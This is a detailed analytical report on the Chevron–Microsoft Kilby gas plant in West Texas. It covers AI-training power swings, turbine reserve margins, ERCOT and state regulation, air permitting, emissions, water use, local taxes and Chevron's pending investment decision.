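Faster fluctuations can damage the turbines themselves. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase of training. A turbine shaft twists slightly under load and springs back at its natural frequencies, some of which often lie in that range. If demand pulses at one of them, the twisting can build up, as a swing goes higher with well-timed pushes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations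 from Training AI* (2026) notes that sudden steps in demand can also set off this kind of resonance and endanger generators.

Data centers have already been involved in such oscillations. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of the field, lists one of 14.7 Hz at a Dominion data center, one of about 11 Hz at a Meta data center and one of about 23 Hz in ERCOT. Training may not have caused all three, because the electronics that convert power for the servers can also become unstable.

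Kilby's turbines will be more exposed to these swings than most because they will be close to the campus and few other machines will help absorb them. Chevron has run remote oil and gas sites without a grid, but that experience is only partly relevant because pumps and compressors do not all stop and start together every few seconds. The isolation does protect other customers from the swings. According to *EasyRider*, some recent data center projects failed to get approval because training could destabilize the grid.

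### Ways to smooth the demand

Meta's solution is a program by Ardestani and colleagues that runs meaningless calculations whenever a chip would otherwise be idle, drawing up to 800 watts per chip. The program reduces this extra load when it detects that it is slowing the real work. It eliminated the training-related swings on a large cluster and slowed the applications by less than 3%.

The program runs all the time. Ardestani and colleagues rejected a version that would start only when power dipped, because it would have required major changes to the training software. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, had described a similar version. Microsoft has therefore worked on the problem itself and may choose a different approach at Pecos.

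The wasted electricity would be cheap in West Texas. If the program filled a 400 MW dip a fifth of the time, it would use about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year. With gas at $2 per million Btu, the fuel would cost about $12 million. The lost computing would cost far more, since even a 1% slowdown would waste several hundred million dollars' worth of equipment.

Hardware can also smooth the power swings without slowing the chips. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply in each server rack that stores enough energy to spread a millisecond jump in demand over 30 seconds or more, which gives the turbines time to follow. Large batteries at the plant could also absorb the swings. A battery that could deliver 400 MW for an hour would cost roughly $100 million at 2025 prices, but cycling every few seconds for years would wear it out faster than occasional backup use.

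Microsoft and Chevron have not disclosed how they will divide this work. The power contract presumably limits how fast the campus's demand may change, since Chevron could hardly promise reliable power otherwise. How steady the demand is also depends on how Microsoft uses the campus. Answering users' requests produces steadier demand than training does, because the requests arrive independently.

### Twelve small turbines first

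The order in which the turbines arrive suits a growing campus. The first 12, all Titan 350s, can produce 456 MW together. If one fails, Microsoft loses little power because the other 11 can still deliver 418 MW.

The first large turbine will produce 290 to 430 MW, depending on the model, but it will add only 38 MW of dependable power because Microsoft cannot safely rely on it until something else can replace its output. If it fails, the plant can guarantee only the 456 MW from its 12 small turbines. A second large turbine will raise the guaranteed supply, with the largest machine out of service, to between 746 and 886 MW.

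The plant's dependable output will therefore lag behind its installed capacity throughout the expansion, which Blum dates from 2028 to 2031. Microsoft could use more of the early capacity if it accepted interruptions to some work whenever the large turbine failed. Training can tolerate occasional interruptions because it can resume from the last saved point, but cloud customers would notice them.

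### How much reserve 19 turbines provide

Whether 19 turbines are enough for the contract's 2.67 GW of firm capacity depends on the model of the seven large ones, which Chevron has not publicly named. GE Vernova rates its three 7HA models at 290, 384 and 430 MW in simple cycle.

Those ratings assume operation at sea level and 59°F. Pecos is about 2,600 feet above sea level, where the thinner air reduces a turbine's output by roughly 9%. An afternoon at 104°F would reduce it by perhaps another 15%. Together they leave about 77% of the rated output. The table gives each total in megawatts, with the difference from 2,670 MW in parentheses.

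| Condition | Seven 290 MW turbines | Seven 384 MW turbines | Seven 430 MW turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 machines, rated output | 2,490 (−180) | 3,140 (+470) | 3,470 (+800) |
| Largest machine out | 2,200 (−470) | 2,760 (+90) | 3,040 (+370) |
| One more large machine in maintenance | 1,910 (−760) | 2,380 (−290) | 2,610 (−60) |
| All 19 machines, hot afternoon at Pecos | 1,910 (−760) | 2,420 (−250) | 2,670 (0) |
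| Two large machines out, hot afternoon at Pecos | 1,470 (−1,200) | 1,830 (−840) | 2,010 (−660) |

None of the three versions could deliver 2.67 GW with two large turbines out of service, even in cool weather at sea level. The version with the largest turbines produces almost exactly 2.67 GW on a hot afternoon with every machine running, and just over 2 GW with two of them out of service. Those figures would fit a plant designed to supply a 2 GW campus in nearly all conditions. The match could be a coincidence, because the heat and altitude losses are estimates.

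Chevron can improve on these figures by scheduling maintenance for the winter and cooling the air that enters the turbines. Cooling works well in a dry climate but may use water. Chevron could also add turbines, since Blum's count is "at least" seven large ones. Batteries can cover a brief shortage in the hottest hours, but not the loss of a turbine for weeks.

A rough calculation shows how much spare capacity reduces power shortages. If each large turbine is broken down 4% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would be out at once for about 260 hours a year, and three or more for about 17 hours. In mild weather at Pecos, a plant with the largest turbines could deliver 2.67 GW with one out and 2 GW with two out. The campus would therefore be short of power for about 260 hours a year if it needed all 2.67 GW, but for about 17 hours if it needed only 2 GW.

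Even 17 hours is a lot for cloud data centers, which often aim for a few minutes of downtime a year. The calculation also leaves out failures that stop all the turbines at once, including the spares, such as a break in the gas pipeline or a freeze-off at the wells.

### The Texas rules and the 2026 freeze

Texas regulates large electricity users mainly through their connection to the grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, created disclosure and curtailment duties for users of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Applicants for a grid connection must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere and any backup generators they plan. They must also show that they control the site and put up money, which discourages speculative requests. New large users must let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. A campus without a grid connection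 avoids these duties.

The law also restricts co-location, to prevent a data center from taking over a power plant that the public relies on. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), told state legislators that these restrictions apply only to co-location with generators that existed before 1 September 2025. Kilby is a new plant, so the restrictions should not affect it even after it connects to the grid.

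On 3 August 2026, six weeks after Microsoft signed its contract, Governor Greg Abbott froze data centers' requests to connect to the grid until all the applicants had been audited. In his letter to the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) wrote that ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. He also complained that some data centers had not answered a state survey on their water and power use.

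ERCOT responded by pausing approvals to start drawing power for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 facilities that had completed all the other steps and would be affected by the end of the year. Their combined demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years. Smaller data centers and mines can still connect, as can other large users such as factories.

Kilby can go ahead because the order covers only connections to the grid, as Blum and TechSpot both reported. The freeze may help Chevron sell its next project, since it makes waiting for the grid less attractive. But one question in the letter is how much of their own power data centers provide, so Texas could later write rules for plants like this one.

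ERCOT planned to file its audit findings on 10 December, a week before the regulator was due to discuss them. On 7 December, Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that the audit was expected later that week, so it was not yet public and the pause had apparently not ended.

### Connecting in 2030 or 2031

The companies plan to connect Kilby to the grid in 2030 or 2031, but they need ERCOT's approval and enough capacity on the power lines. Boland told Argus that the companies had already secured the equipment for the connection.

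ERCOT now studies large requests together instead of one at a time. The first group, called Batch Zero, includes about 205 GW of eligible requests, according to Vegas. Each project will learn how many megawatts it may draw in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT expected to publish the transmission plan for this group in fall 2027 and to accept applications for the next group starting in summer 2027. Neither Microsoft nor Chevron has announced whether the campus is in Batch Zero. If it is not, it could still connect by 2031, but there would be little time to build new lines after the study.

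The applicants also have to submit computer models showing how their equipment will behave when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models by 20 August and found only about 18% acceptable on the first try. Kilby would have an advantage here, because after two or three years of operation Microsoft could submit measurements of its actual demand.

The connection could serve two purposes that require different approvals. Kilby needs permission to connect as a generator if it is to sell surplus power, and Microsoft needs permission to connect as a large user if the campus is to draw backup power. A 400 MW import connection would replace one large turbine, while replacing the whole plant would take 2 GW or more. The companies have not said which they want.

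One option in ERCOT's new process lets large customers connect if they agree to let ERCOT reduce their use of grid power when local lines are overloaded. This would suit a small backup connection. An ordinary data center would lose computing time during each reduction, but Microsoft could usually fall back on Kilby's turbines.

Before connecting the plant to the grid, the operators have to match its frequency, voltage and timing to the grid's. Once the two are connected, a turbine failure at Kilby becomes a minor event because the grid can replace the lost power. The operators can then keep less reserve on site, which leaves more of the plant's capacity to sell or to supply a larger campus.

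The grid backup will be least dependable in a severe winter storm. A freeze that interrupts Kilby's gas supply would probably affect other Texas power plants at the same time, and Senate Bill 6 lets the grid operator cut off large users in such an emergency. The grid connection mainly protects against failures at the plant, which are much more common than such freezes.

Jeff Gustavson of Chevron told Blum that the project could connect to the grid when the grid catches up, but that there was no urgency. Microsoft pays for the capacity with or without a connection, so Chevron's revenue does not depend on it. Microsoft has more reason to hurry, since it bears most of the cost when its chips stand idle.

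The table compares this plan with the alternatives. The main advantage of running without the grid is speed. The prices are the estimates for Kilby and the Texas wholesale averages from 2024 and 2025.

| | Grid only | Isolated plant | Plant with grid backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on ERCOT's study and new lines, with the first allocations for 2028 | First power in 2028 with turbines reserved early, but after 2031 with a new order | Same start, with backup from 2030 or 2031 |
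| Cost | $30–35 per MWh, plus delivery and connection | About $80–95 per MWh, including reserve machines | Cost of the plant plus the connection, minus income from surplus power |
| Reliability | Many plants share the reserve, but ERCOT can cut large users in an emergency | Depends on 19 turbines and one gas pipeline | Best in ordinary failures, but both sources can fail in a winter storm |
| Effect on others | Raises demand and may require new lines | No use of the grid, but competition for gas, turbines and labor | Can relieve or strain the grid, and other customers may share the cost of lines |

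### Whether households are shielded from the cost

Boland's claim that the arrangement shields ordinary customers is true of wires and grid power while Kilby is disconnected from the grid. Households also would not pay if the project failed, because its owners and Microsoft would bear the loss.

Once the campus connects to the grid, it will be subject to Texas's charges for high-voltage lines. The state divides most of the cost of these lines according to demand at the grid's peaks in June, July, August and September. At recent rates of roughly $70 per kilowatt, a customer drawing 2 GW at those four peaks would pay about $140 million a year. If Microsoft ran the campus on Kilby's turbines at those times, it would pay almost nothing, even if utilities had built lines large enough to supply the whole campus. Other customers would then cover much of the cost of those lines. Senate Bill 6 requires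 regulators to review this method, so it may change by 2030.

By contrast, if Kilby exported several hundred megawatts to the grid when power was scarce, it would lower wholesale prices for everyone. But the plant will have the least power to spare on hot afternoons, when Texans often need it most. Households would gain more if the plant were required to sell power during shortages than if its owners could choose when to sell, and the companies have not promised either arrangement.

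Even without a grid connection, Kilby would raise household electricity bills slightly by raising the price of gas. At 2 GW, it will burn about 0.4% of US gas production. If each 1% increase in demand raises the national gas price by 2%, Kilby would add about 2.5 cents per million Btu. A typical Texas home uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so its electricity would cost about $3 more a year if gas plants set the price of all that power. The effect would be smaller when pipelines out of West Texas are full, because the gas Kilby burns could not have reached other markets anyway. On the same assumptions, Joulent's 25 GW of planned projects would add about $30 a year.

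The effect of competition for turbines is harder to put into dollars. Kilby's seven large machines take up five to eight weeks of GE Vernova's planned output of 20 GW a year, and every later buyer waits that much longer. A new combined-cycle plant also cost about $1,000 more per kilowatt in 2025 than a few years earlier. If a developer has to recover 10% of that extra cost each year and runs the plant 60% of the time, its power costs about $19 more per megawatt-hour. Data centers caused only part of the increase, and Kilby caused only a small part of the data centers' share. The same is true of the rise in wages for electricians and construction crews, whom utilities also need.

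These indirect effects would remain even if Microsoft used the grid, because somebody would still have to build power plants for the campus. But an isolated campus leaves fewer turbines for other buyers because it needs its own reserve capacity.

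## Permits, emissions, water and local taxes

Chevron cannot build Kilby without an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, though the plant can start up without the grid operator's approval. TCEQ's commissioners are due to consider the permit application on 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TCEQ to Weigh Guadalupe River Permit Settlement, New Power Plant* (2026).

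### The approvals the plant needs

Texas has no state board that decides where power plants may go, and its counties have no general zoning power, so a developer with land needs permits only for particular effects of the plant. The developer needs a stormwater permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) before construction starts. The gas pipeline needs a permit from the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, and large water wells may need one from the local groundwater district. Once the plant is running, it will also need a federal operating permit, which TCEQ issues.

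The air permits are the most demanding of these because the plant is so large. Energy Forge One has applied for a state permit and two federal ones, one of which covers only greenhouse gases. The federal permits fall under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration program, which covers big new sources of pollution in places that meet national air standards. The applicant has to use the best pollution controls the regulator considers affordable and show with computer models that the plant won't raise local air pollution above the limits.

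TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* sets out the permitting steps. Energy Forge One applied almost a month before Chevron publicly named West Texas as its first site.

| Step | What happens | Date for Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company lists every source of pollution and its controls | 17 October 2025 |
| First notice | Residents can comment and request a meeting or a hearing | 24 October 2025 |
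| Preliminary decision | TCEQ staff finish their technical review and draft a permit | Early June 2026 |
| Public meeting | Residents question the company and the agency | 10 June 2026 |
| Response to comments | The executive director answers the comments and makes a decision | After the June meeting |
| Commissioners' meeting | The commissioners rule on any hearing requests and on the permit | 16 December 2026 |

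That is 14 months, although the application was on TCEQ's expedited track, for which applicants pay extra. A large air permit in Texas commonly takes about a year. Projects using smaller machines can get permits much faster. Inside Climate News, an environmental news site, described a developer near San Antonio that applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW and received its permit on 14 January. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reported that Texas was letting data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, whereas Kilby is going through a slower and more open process.

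TCEQ's executive director can normally issue a permit that nobody contests. Under the agency's rules, a hearing request sends the application to the commissioners, so Kilby's place on their agenda probably means that somebody has requested a hearing.

A contested case hearing resembles a trial before an administrative judge and can add months to permitting. For Wolf Hollow III, a proposed gas plant near Granbury, the commissioners allowed 180 days for a hearing on air quality, human health and livestock, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* says the commissioners denied every hearing request for Fermi's Project Matador near Amarillo, against the advice of the state's public interest office.

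At Sandow Lakes, a 1.2 GW plant east of Austin, three months passed between the staff's approval and the commissioners' meeting. TCEQ's *Decision of the Executive Director* (2025), dated 24 July, states that the approval did not yet authorize construction. The commissioners considered the neighbors' hearing requests on 22 October, and the plant had its permit by the end of that month.

Kilby's opponents face a harder case than Granbury's. Anyone requesting a hearing must show that the plant's emissions would harm them in a way not common to the general public, and must state how far away their property is. The site is about 26 miles by road from the highway junction at Pecos, so few people live close enough to qualify. The hearing cannot cover property values, noise, traffic safety or zoning. No one can request a hearing on the greenhouse gas permit, which rules out a challenge to the plant's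 carbon dioxide emissions.

### The governor's pause and his successor's promise

Governor Greg Abbott's August freeze did not affect Kilby because it applied only to grid connections. His 21 September order to TCEQ had no exception for off-grid projects. He told the agency to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects" (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). TCEQ's interim executive director later described the pause as covering infrastructure "directly supporting data centers". Both descriptions include a power plant whose only customer is a data center.

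Public Citizen found more than a dozen data center plans still advancing, including at least six with new stormwater permits. TCEQ suspended those permits and then shut down its automated filing system. The pause ended on 13 November, when Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that Public Citizen called on the commissioners to resign because TCEQ had resumed permitting before the findings were published.

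Permit approvals may not continue for long. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data center approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. She takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). If the commissioners approve Kilby on 16 December, Chevron will have its permit before she takes office. If they order a 180-day hearing instead, it will run until about June 2027, and the final decision will come under Hinojosa. The commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so she could not replace them all at once, but Abbott stopped the permits in September without replacing any of them.

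### What would come out of the stacks

TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists the annual emissions limits Energy Forge One requested. These limits may have changed during the review. The figures are in US tons (2,000 pounds), which are about 10% lighter than metric tonnes.

| Pollutant | Requested US tons per year | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 11,548,876 | Warms the climate |
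| Nitrogen oxides | 886 | Help form ozone, which irritates the lungs |
| Carbon monoxide | 692 | Poisonous at high concentrations |
| Ammonia | 684 | Helps form fine particles |
| Fine particles | 605 | Heart and lung disease |
| Methane | 317 | Warms the climate |
| Volatile organic compounds | 269 | Help form ozone |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 195 | Irritates the lungs |
| Sulfur dioxide | 177 | Irritates the lungs and helps form fine particles |
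| Hazardous air pollutants | 139 | Cancer and other serious illness |

The ammonia comes from the pollution controls. The plant will inject ammonia into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, then pass the mixture over a catalyst, which converts most of the ammonia and nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Some ammonia escapes unreacted. A separate catalyst will reduce carbon monoxide and organic compounds.

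Kilby would be fairly clean for its size compared with other new Texas gas plants. The 519 MW of generators near San Antonio may emit 133 tons of particles a year, about a fifth more per megawatt than Kilby. Sandow Lakes may emit 460 tons of ammonia, about 60% more per megawatt than Kilby. But Kilby's hazardous pollutants would still total more than five times the 25 tons at which federal rules classify a plant as a major source.

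TCEQ's reviewers concluded that the emissions would not pose a significant risk to health or the environment, according to Ecoportal's *Texas avanza con los permisos para la nueva central eléctrica* (2026). The site is remote, so exhaust spreads out before it reaches a town. But ozone is a regional problem, and the oil industry already emits large amounts of the gases that form it.

Ecoportal, citing the database Oil & Gas Watch, reports that the application was for up to 2,869 MW from two combined-cycle turbines and 15 simple-cycle ones. Chevron's later slides show 19 turbines, two more than in the application, so the company may have changed the design. If it has kept the two combined-cycle units, the plant will burn somewhat less gas than an all-simple-cycle one. At 2,869 MW, the plant would have only about 200 MW to spare above the contracted capacity, less than the output of one large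 turbine.

### Eight million tonnes of carbon dioxide

At a steady 2 GW and the illustrative heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, Kilby would burn about 17,000 million Btu of gas an hour. Burning a million Btu of gas releases 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The plant would therefore emit about 900 tonnes an hour, or 7.9 million tonnes a year, roughly the annual emissions of 1.7 million American cars.

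The application's figure is higher, at about 10.5 million tonnes when converted from US tons. The same calculation gives that result for a plant running at 2.67 GW all year, so the two figures differ only in the plant's assumed output. The requested limit is also typical for a gas plant. Deceleration, a Texas environmental news site, reported that GW Ranch, a proposed 7.65 GW project in neighboring Pecos County, could emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is slightly more per gigawatt than Kilby.

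### Methane from the gas fields

The 317 tons of methane in the application cover only the power plant. Far more methane is likely to escape from the wells, compressors and pipelines that supply the plant. Satellite measurements in 2018 and 2019 put losses in the Permian at 3.7% of the gas produced. Later surveys have generally found lower rates, though estimates vary widely with the method and the part of the basin.

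Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but lasts only about a decade in the air, so its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide depends on the period measured. A tonne of methane from fossil fuels has about 30 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century and more than 80 times over 20 years. At 2 GW, Kilby would burn about 2.8 million tonnes of methane a year.

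| Share of the gas that leaks | Methane released per year | Equivalent carbon dioxide over 100 years | Equivalent carbon dioxide over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,000 tonnes | 0.8 million tonnes | 2.3 million tonnes |
| 2% | 56,000 tonnes | 1.7 million tonnes | 4.6 million tonnes |
| 3.7% | 104,000 tonnes | 3.1 million tonnes | 8.6 million tonnes |

At the highest rate, the leaks would cause more warming over 20 years than the carbon dioxide from the plant. Chevron could reduce them at its own wells, but it has less control over gas it buys at the Waha Hub. Some of the leaks would happen even without Kilby, because producers drill for the oil.

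### Whether Kilby would burn gas that producers now flare

When producers cannot sell their gas, they may flare it, or burn it at the well. The Miami Herald wrote that Kilby "converts what would otherwise be flared gas" into electricity. If that were true of all its fuel, the plant would add little carbon dioxide, because the gas would burn either way. It would also reduce methane emissions, since flares leave some gas unburned.

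The article gave no evidence for the claim, and the plant's design makes it unlikely. Kilby will connect to the Waha Hub, where the gas has already reached the pipeline network. Flaring happens mostly at wells without a pipeline or during interruptions, while Kilby needs a steady supply for 20 years. Kilby would also need about 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than the 0.25 billion flared at sites scattered across the basin if Permian producers flare about 1% of their gas.

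A weaker version of the claim is plausible. When the pipelines are full, a large local buyer makes room for gas that another producer might have flared. But that producer might instead have closed the well, as some did in 2026, in which case Kilby would enable extra oil and gas production. Once the new pipelines open, most of the gas Kilby burns could otherwise have gone to customers on the coast, who may then burn less gas or buy it elsewhere.

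### Microsoft's climate pledges

In 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it and its suppliers emit. It also set goals to match its annual electricity use with purchases of renewable power by 2025, and its hourly use with carbon-free power by 2030. Under the hourly goal, solar power bought at noon would no longer offset gas power used at midnight. Microsoft has since relaxed its goals, as Blum noted.

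Kilby's 8 million tonnes would equal more than half of Microsoft's worldwide emissions, which the company reported as roughly 15 million tonnes for its 2024 fiscal year, including its suppliers. That total was about 23% higher than in 2020. Microsoft's own operations and purchased electricity accounted for only about 0.4 million tonnes of it, because accounting rules let the company subtract the clean power it pays for. Without that subtraction, emissions from its electricity use were about 10 million tonnes.

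The same rules may let Microsoft keep much of Kilby's emissions out of its accounts. The plant's owners will report the stack emissions as their own, and Microsoft will report them as emissions from purchased power. Microsoft may then be able to offset them with certificates from wind and solar farms elsewhere. If it owned the turbines, it would have to report the emissions as its own and could not use renewable certificates to offset them.

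The main argument against the contract is its timing. It starts two years before the 2030 deadline and runs until about 2048. Annual matching would still be possible, since 5 GW of wind turbines running at 40% of capacity would produce as much electricity in a year as the campus uses. Hourly matching is much harder to reconcile with Kilby, because no outside wind or solar farm can supply the campus while it has no grid connection.

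Microsoft could still become carbon negative by paying others to remove carbon dioxide. At $100 a tonne, a low price for methods that store it permanently, offsetting Kilby's emissions would cost about $800 million a year. That is about $46 per megawatt-hour, roughly half the estimated price of the power. Planting trees costs less, but fire or logging can release the carbon again. Neither company has announced that it will buy removals for this plant.

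Jeff Gustavson told Blum that the climate "is still very important" to Microsoft and Chevron, and that the companies would keep working to balance reliability, cost and cleaner energy. He also argued that AI should help fight climate change over time, which may prove true but is not a plan for reducing this plant's emissions. The more concrete measures are at very different stages.

| Measure | What the companies have said | Status at Kilby |
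|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | Possible at every gas plant | Chevron ruled it out in its permit filings |
| Solar power | Room to add it later | Mentioned, with no size or date |
| Batteries | Backup for failures and sudden changes in demand | Planned, but for reliability |
| Geothermal power | A clean source "eventually" | Mentioned only as a general possibility |
| Grid connection | 2030 or 2031 | Planned, but without ERCOT's approval |

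No published contract commits either company to lower emissions through any of these measures. Batteries charged by gas turbines don't make the power clean.

Carbon capture would reduce Kilby's emissions the most. Capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide would cut emissions by about 7 million tonnes a year and bring in about $600 million a year for 12 years through the federal tax credit of $85 a tonne. Chevron still rejected it, which suggests that it would be expensive. Gas turbine exhaust is only about 4% carbon dioxide, and capture needs a lot of heat, which a simple-cycle plant has no equipment to recover. Federal rules required Chevron to consider capture as a possible control for greenhouse gases, but not to install it if it was too expensive.

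CPV Basin Ranch is a competing combined-cycle gas plant proposed in the same part of West Texas. *Preliminary Air Permit*, a summary of its application, describes the project as having the potential to include a carbon capture system. The developer is not committed to building one, but designing the plant with space for it makes it cheaper to add later.

Solar power is easier to add, and West Texas is one of the best places for it. A gigawatt of panels would produce about 300 MW on average, or 15% of what the campus needs, and cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 million tonnes a year. The panels would cover roughly 6,000 acres, three times the area of the Kilby site. Even with a very large solar farm, gas would still generate most of the campus's electricity unless the owners also bought enough batteries to last through the night.

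### Water for the plant and the campus

Chevron plans to run the plant on brackish groundwater, which is too salty to drink, according to its announcement, reprinted in tED Magazine's *Chevron and Microsoft Sign 20-Year Texas Power Deal*. The announcement does not give a volume or a cooling method. Microsoft intends to cool the campus with a sealed loop that it fills once.

The plant's water use depends mostly on how it makes power. A simple-cycle turbine has no steam to condense, so it needs water mainly for washing and for cooling its intake air on hot days. A combined-cycle plant needs more, especially if it has evaporative cooling towers. Plants with these towers use about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If all of Kilby worked that way at 2 GW, it would use nearly 10 million gallons a day, about eight times as much as all the households in Reeves County. With mostly simple-cycle turbines,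 it will use far less. Chevron could reduce this further by cooling the steam with air, as CPV Basin Ranch plans to do.

Using brackish water leaves drinking water for the towns, but it may still lower the aquifer. The Pecos Valley Aquifer, the area's main source of groundwater, holds both fresh and salty water. Decades of irrigation lowered its water level by more than 200 feet in parts of south-central Reeves County before farmers cut back in the 1970s. The Kilby site is in the same part of the county, about 20 miles south of Pecos. A new well there could lower the water level for neighbors, and in some places heavy pumping can draw salty water into fresher layers. The risk could be small, but nobody can judge it without knowing which layer Chevron will pump from and how much water it will take.

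Texas Pacific Land may supply some of this water as part of its services to the project. The company already sells water to oil producers and has been building a test plant at Orla, in northern Reeves County, to remove salt from produced water, the very salty water that comes up with oil. The plant has a planned capacity of 10,000 barrels (420,000 gallons) a day. Produced water would be a better source than the aquifer because the oil industry has far more of it than it can use and pumps most of it back underground. So far, Chevron says only that it is "working to advance solutions" for reusing it.

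### Jobs and tax revenue

Microsoft expects more than 6,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones at the campus, according to Orrick, compared with Chevron's figure of almost 2,000 jobs. The companies have not explained whether the two forecasts overlap. Chevron's figure may include jobs outside the plant, because companies often count jobs at suppliers and local businesses among those a project "supports". Most of the permanent jobs will probably be at the data center, since gas plants need few permanent workers.

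Chevron expects the project to generate more than $10 billion in state and local tax revenue, but doesn't say which taxes it counted or over how many years. If the plant cost $7 billion and never lost value, a 2% property tax would bring in $140 million a year, or $2.8 billion over 20 years. The actual total would be lower because the plant's taxable value will fall as it ages. State production tax on the gas it burns might add a few hundred million dollars. Most of the $10 billion must therefore come from other sources, presumably the data center and its equipment, or from a much longer period.

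Tax breaks could reduce the revenue considerably. Texas lets cities and counties waive part of their property taxes for up to ten years. A separate state program can halve the value on which a new power plant pays school operating taxes for ten years, if the governor, the state comptroller and the school district agree. For a $7 billion plant taxed at about 0.65%, that would save the owners up to $23 million a year. Large data centers can also avoid state sales tax on their servers. That exemption may be worth far more, because a campus like Microsoft's needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

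Chevron's announcement does not mention a tax break for Kilby or indicate whether the $10 billion allows for one. Tax breaks for data centers are a current issue in Texas. On 17 November, The Gilmer Mirror reported in a headline that cities and counties are forgoing $1 billion in local taxes for data centers in exchange for minimal job guarantees.

Reeves County's schools may also have to give up some of the money. Texas takes some property tax from districts with high taxable wealth to fund schools elsewhere, and oil has put the local district in that group. The county would keep what it collects, and because it has only about 4,000 households, even a modest payment would be large per household. At a county tax rate of 0.4%, for example, a $7 billion plant would bring in $28 million in its first year, or $7,000 per household.

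### What local people think

TCEQ's *Public Meeting* notice invited residents to comment on the plant at a civic center in Pecos on the evening of 10 June. The companies had not yet signed their contract, so the plant had no confirmed customer at the time. There is little published evidence of what residents think of it. Nobody has published a poll of the county, and a hearing request doesn't show how many people share the objection.

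The county has reasons to welcome the project. It has had drilling rigs, flares and truck traffic for years, and its economy depends on the price of oil. A plant with a 20-year contract would provide steadier tax revenue. Chevron has also promised to limit noise and light, which could interfere with the telescopes at the McDonald Observatory, less than 50 miles away.

Disputes elsewhere in Texas suggest what could turn residents against Kilby. In Granbury, people who already lived near gas plants and a Bitcoin mine blamed the mine's constant low-frequency noise for health problems, and then opposed another gas plant. Neighbors of the Sandow Lakes plant formed a group called Move the Gas Plant. Opposition to data centers grew across the state in 2026 among both Republicans and Democrats, who worried about the grid, pollution and water. Concerns about the grid do not apply to Kilby while it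 is disconnected, and far fewer people live near it. Water is the most likely source of conflict, because ranchers and farmers well beyond the site depend on the same aquifers.

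## From contract to construction: the investment decision and the schedule

By early December 2026, Chevron had not announced a final investment decision on Kilby. On 31 July it had said it expected to decide later in the year. Its 2027 budget, published on 2 December, sets money aside for the project. This is the best sign since July of what Chevron intends, but the company could leave the money unspent if it doesn't approve the plant.

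### What Chevron needs before it approves the plant

Investors decide whether to fund a project by comparing its cost with its income. The Microsoft contract largely fixes the income, so most of the remaining work concerns the cost and the chance that something will stop construction.

| Condition | Latest evidence | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Microsoft signed for 20 years on 22 June | Yes |
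| Turbines and electrical equipment | Joulent called the supply chain "secured" in June | Probably, though neither company has confirmed firm orders |
| Air permit | State commissioners consider it on 16 December | No |
| Gas supply | Chevron had some work left in June | Unknown |
| Construction contract | Work was in progress on 31 July | Not announced |
| Firm cost | Chevron was still finalizing estimates in June | Unknown |
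| Partner's approval | Joulent has found an investor of its own | Unknown |
| Loans | The contract is suitable for project financing | Not announced |

Only the customer contract is certainly complete. Loans are the only item Chevron could do without, because it can pay for construction itself and borrow later.

The construction contract and the firm cost depend on each other. In July, Chevron referred to "EPC" (engineering, procurement and construction) activities. Engineers first design the plant in enough detail for a builder to price it. The builder then offers either a fixed price, which includes a premium for the risk of overruns, or a lower estimate, with the owner paying whatever the work turns out to cost. Suppose the construction work at Kilby is expected to cost $3 billion and a builder wants 15% more for a fixed price. The owners would pay an extra $450 million to avoid an overrun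 that might be larger or might never happen. Contractors are scarce, so they can ask for a high premium or refuse to offer a fixed price.

Owners usually want an estimate accurate to within 10% or 20% before they approve a plant, but even a 10% error can noticeably change the return. In the earlier price illustration, the return is 15% if the plant costs the expected $7 billion, about 17% if it costs 10% less, and about 13% if it costs 10% more. Chevron could therefore still meet its "mid-teens" target after a modest overrun, but not after a large one.

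Chevron may also approve the plant in parts. Its June announcement described "a phased, modular approach", and the 12 small turbines could start running well before the large ones arrive. Approval of only the first phase would still count as a final investment decision, so the number of megawatts approved will matter as much as the approval itself.

### Spending before the decision and the cost of stopping

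Chevron and its partner could spend money before the investment decision, and Chevron (2026) confirmed that it had already invested in power in 2025. An owner can pay for design work, land, permit applications and installments on equipment before it approves a plant. It can usually also clear and level the site, but it can't install turbines without an air permit.

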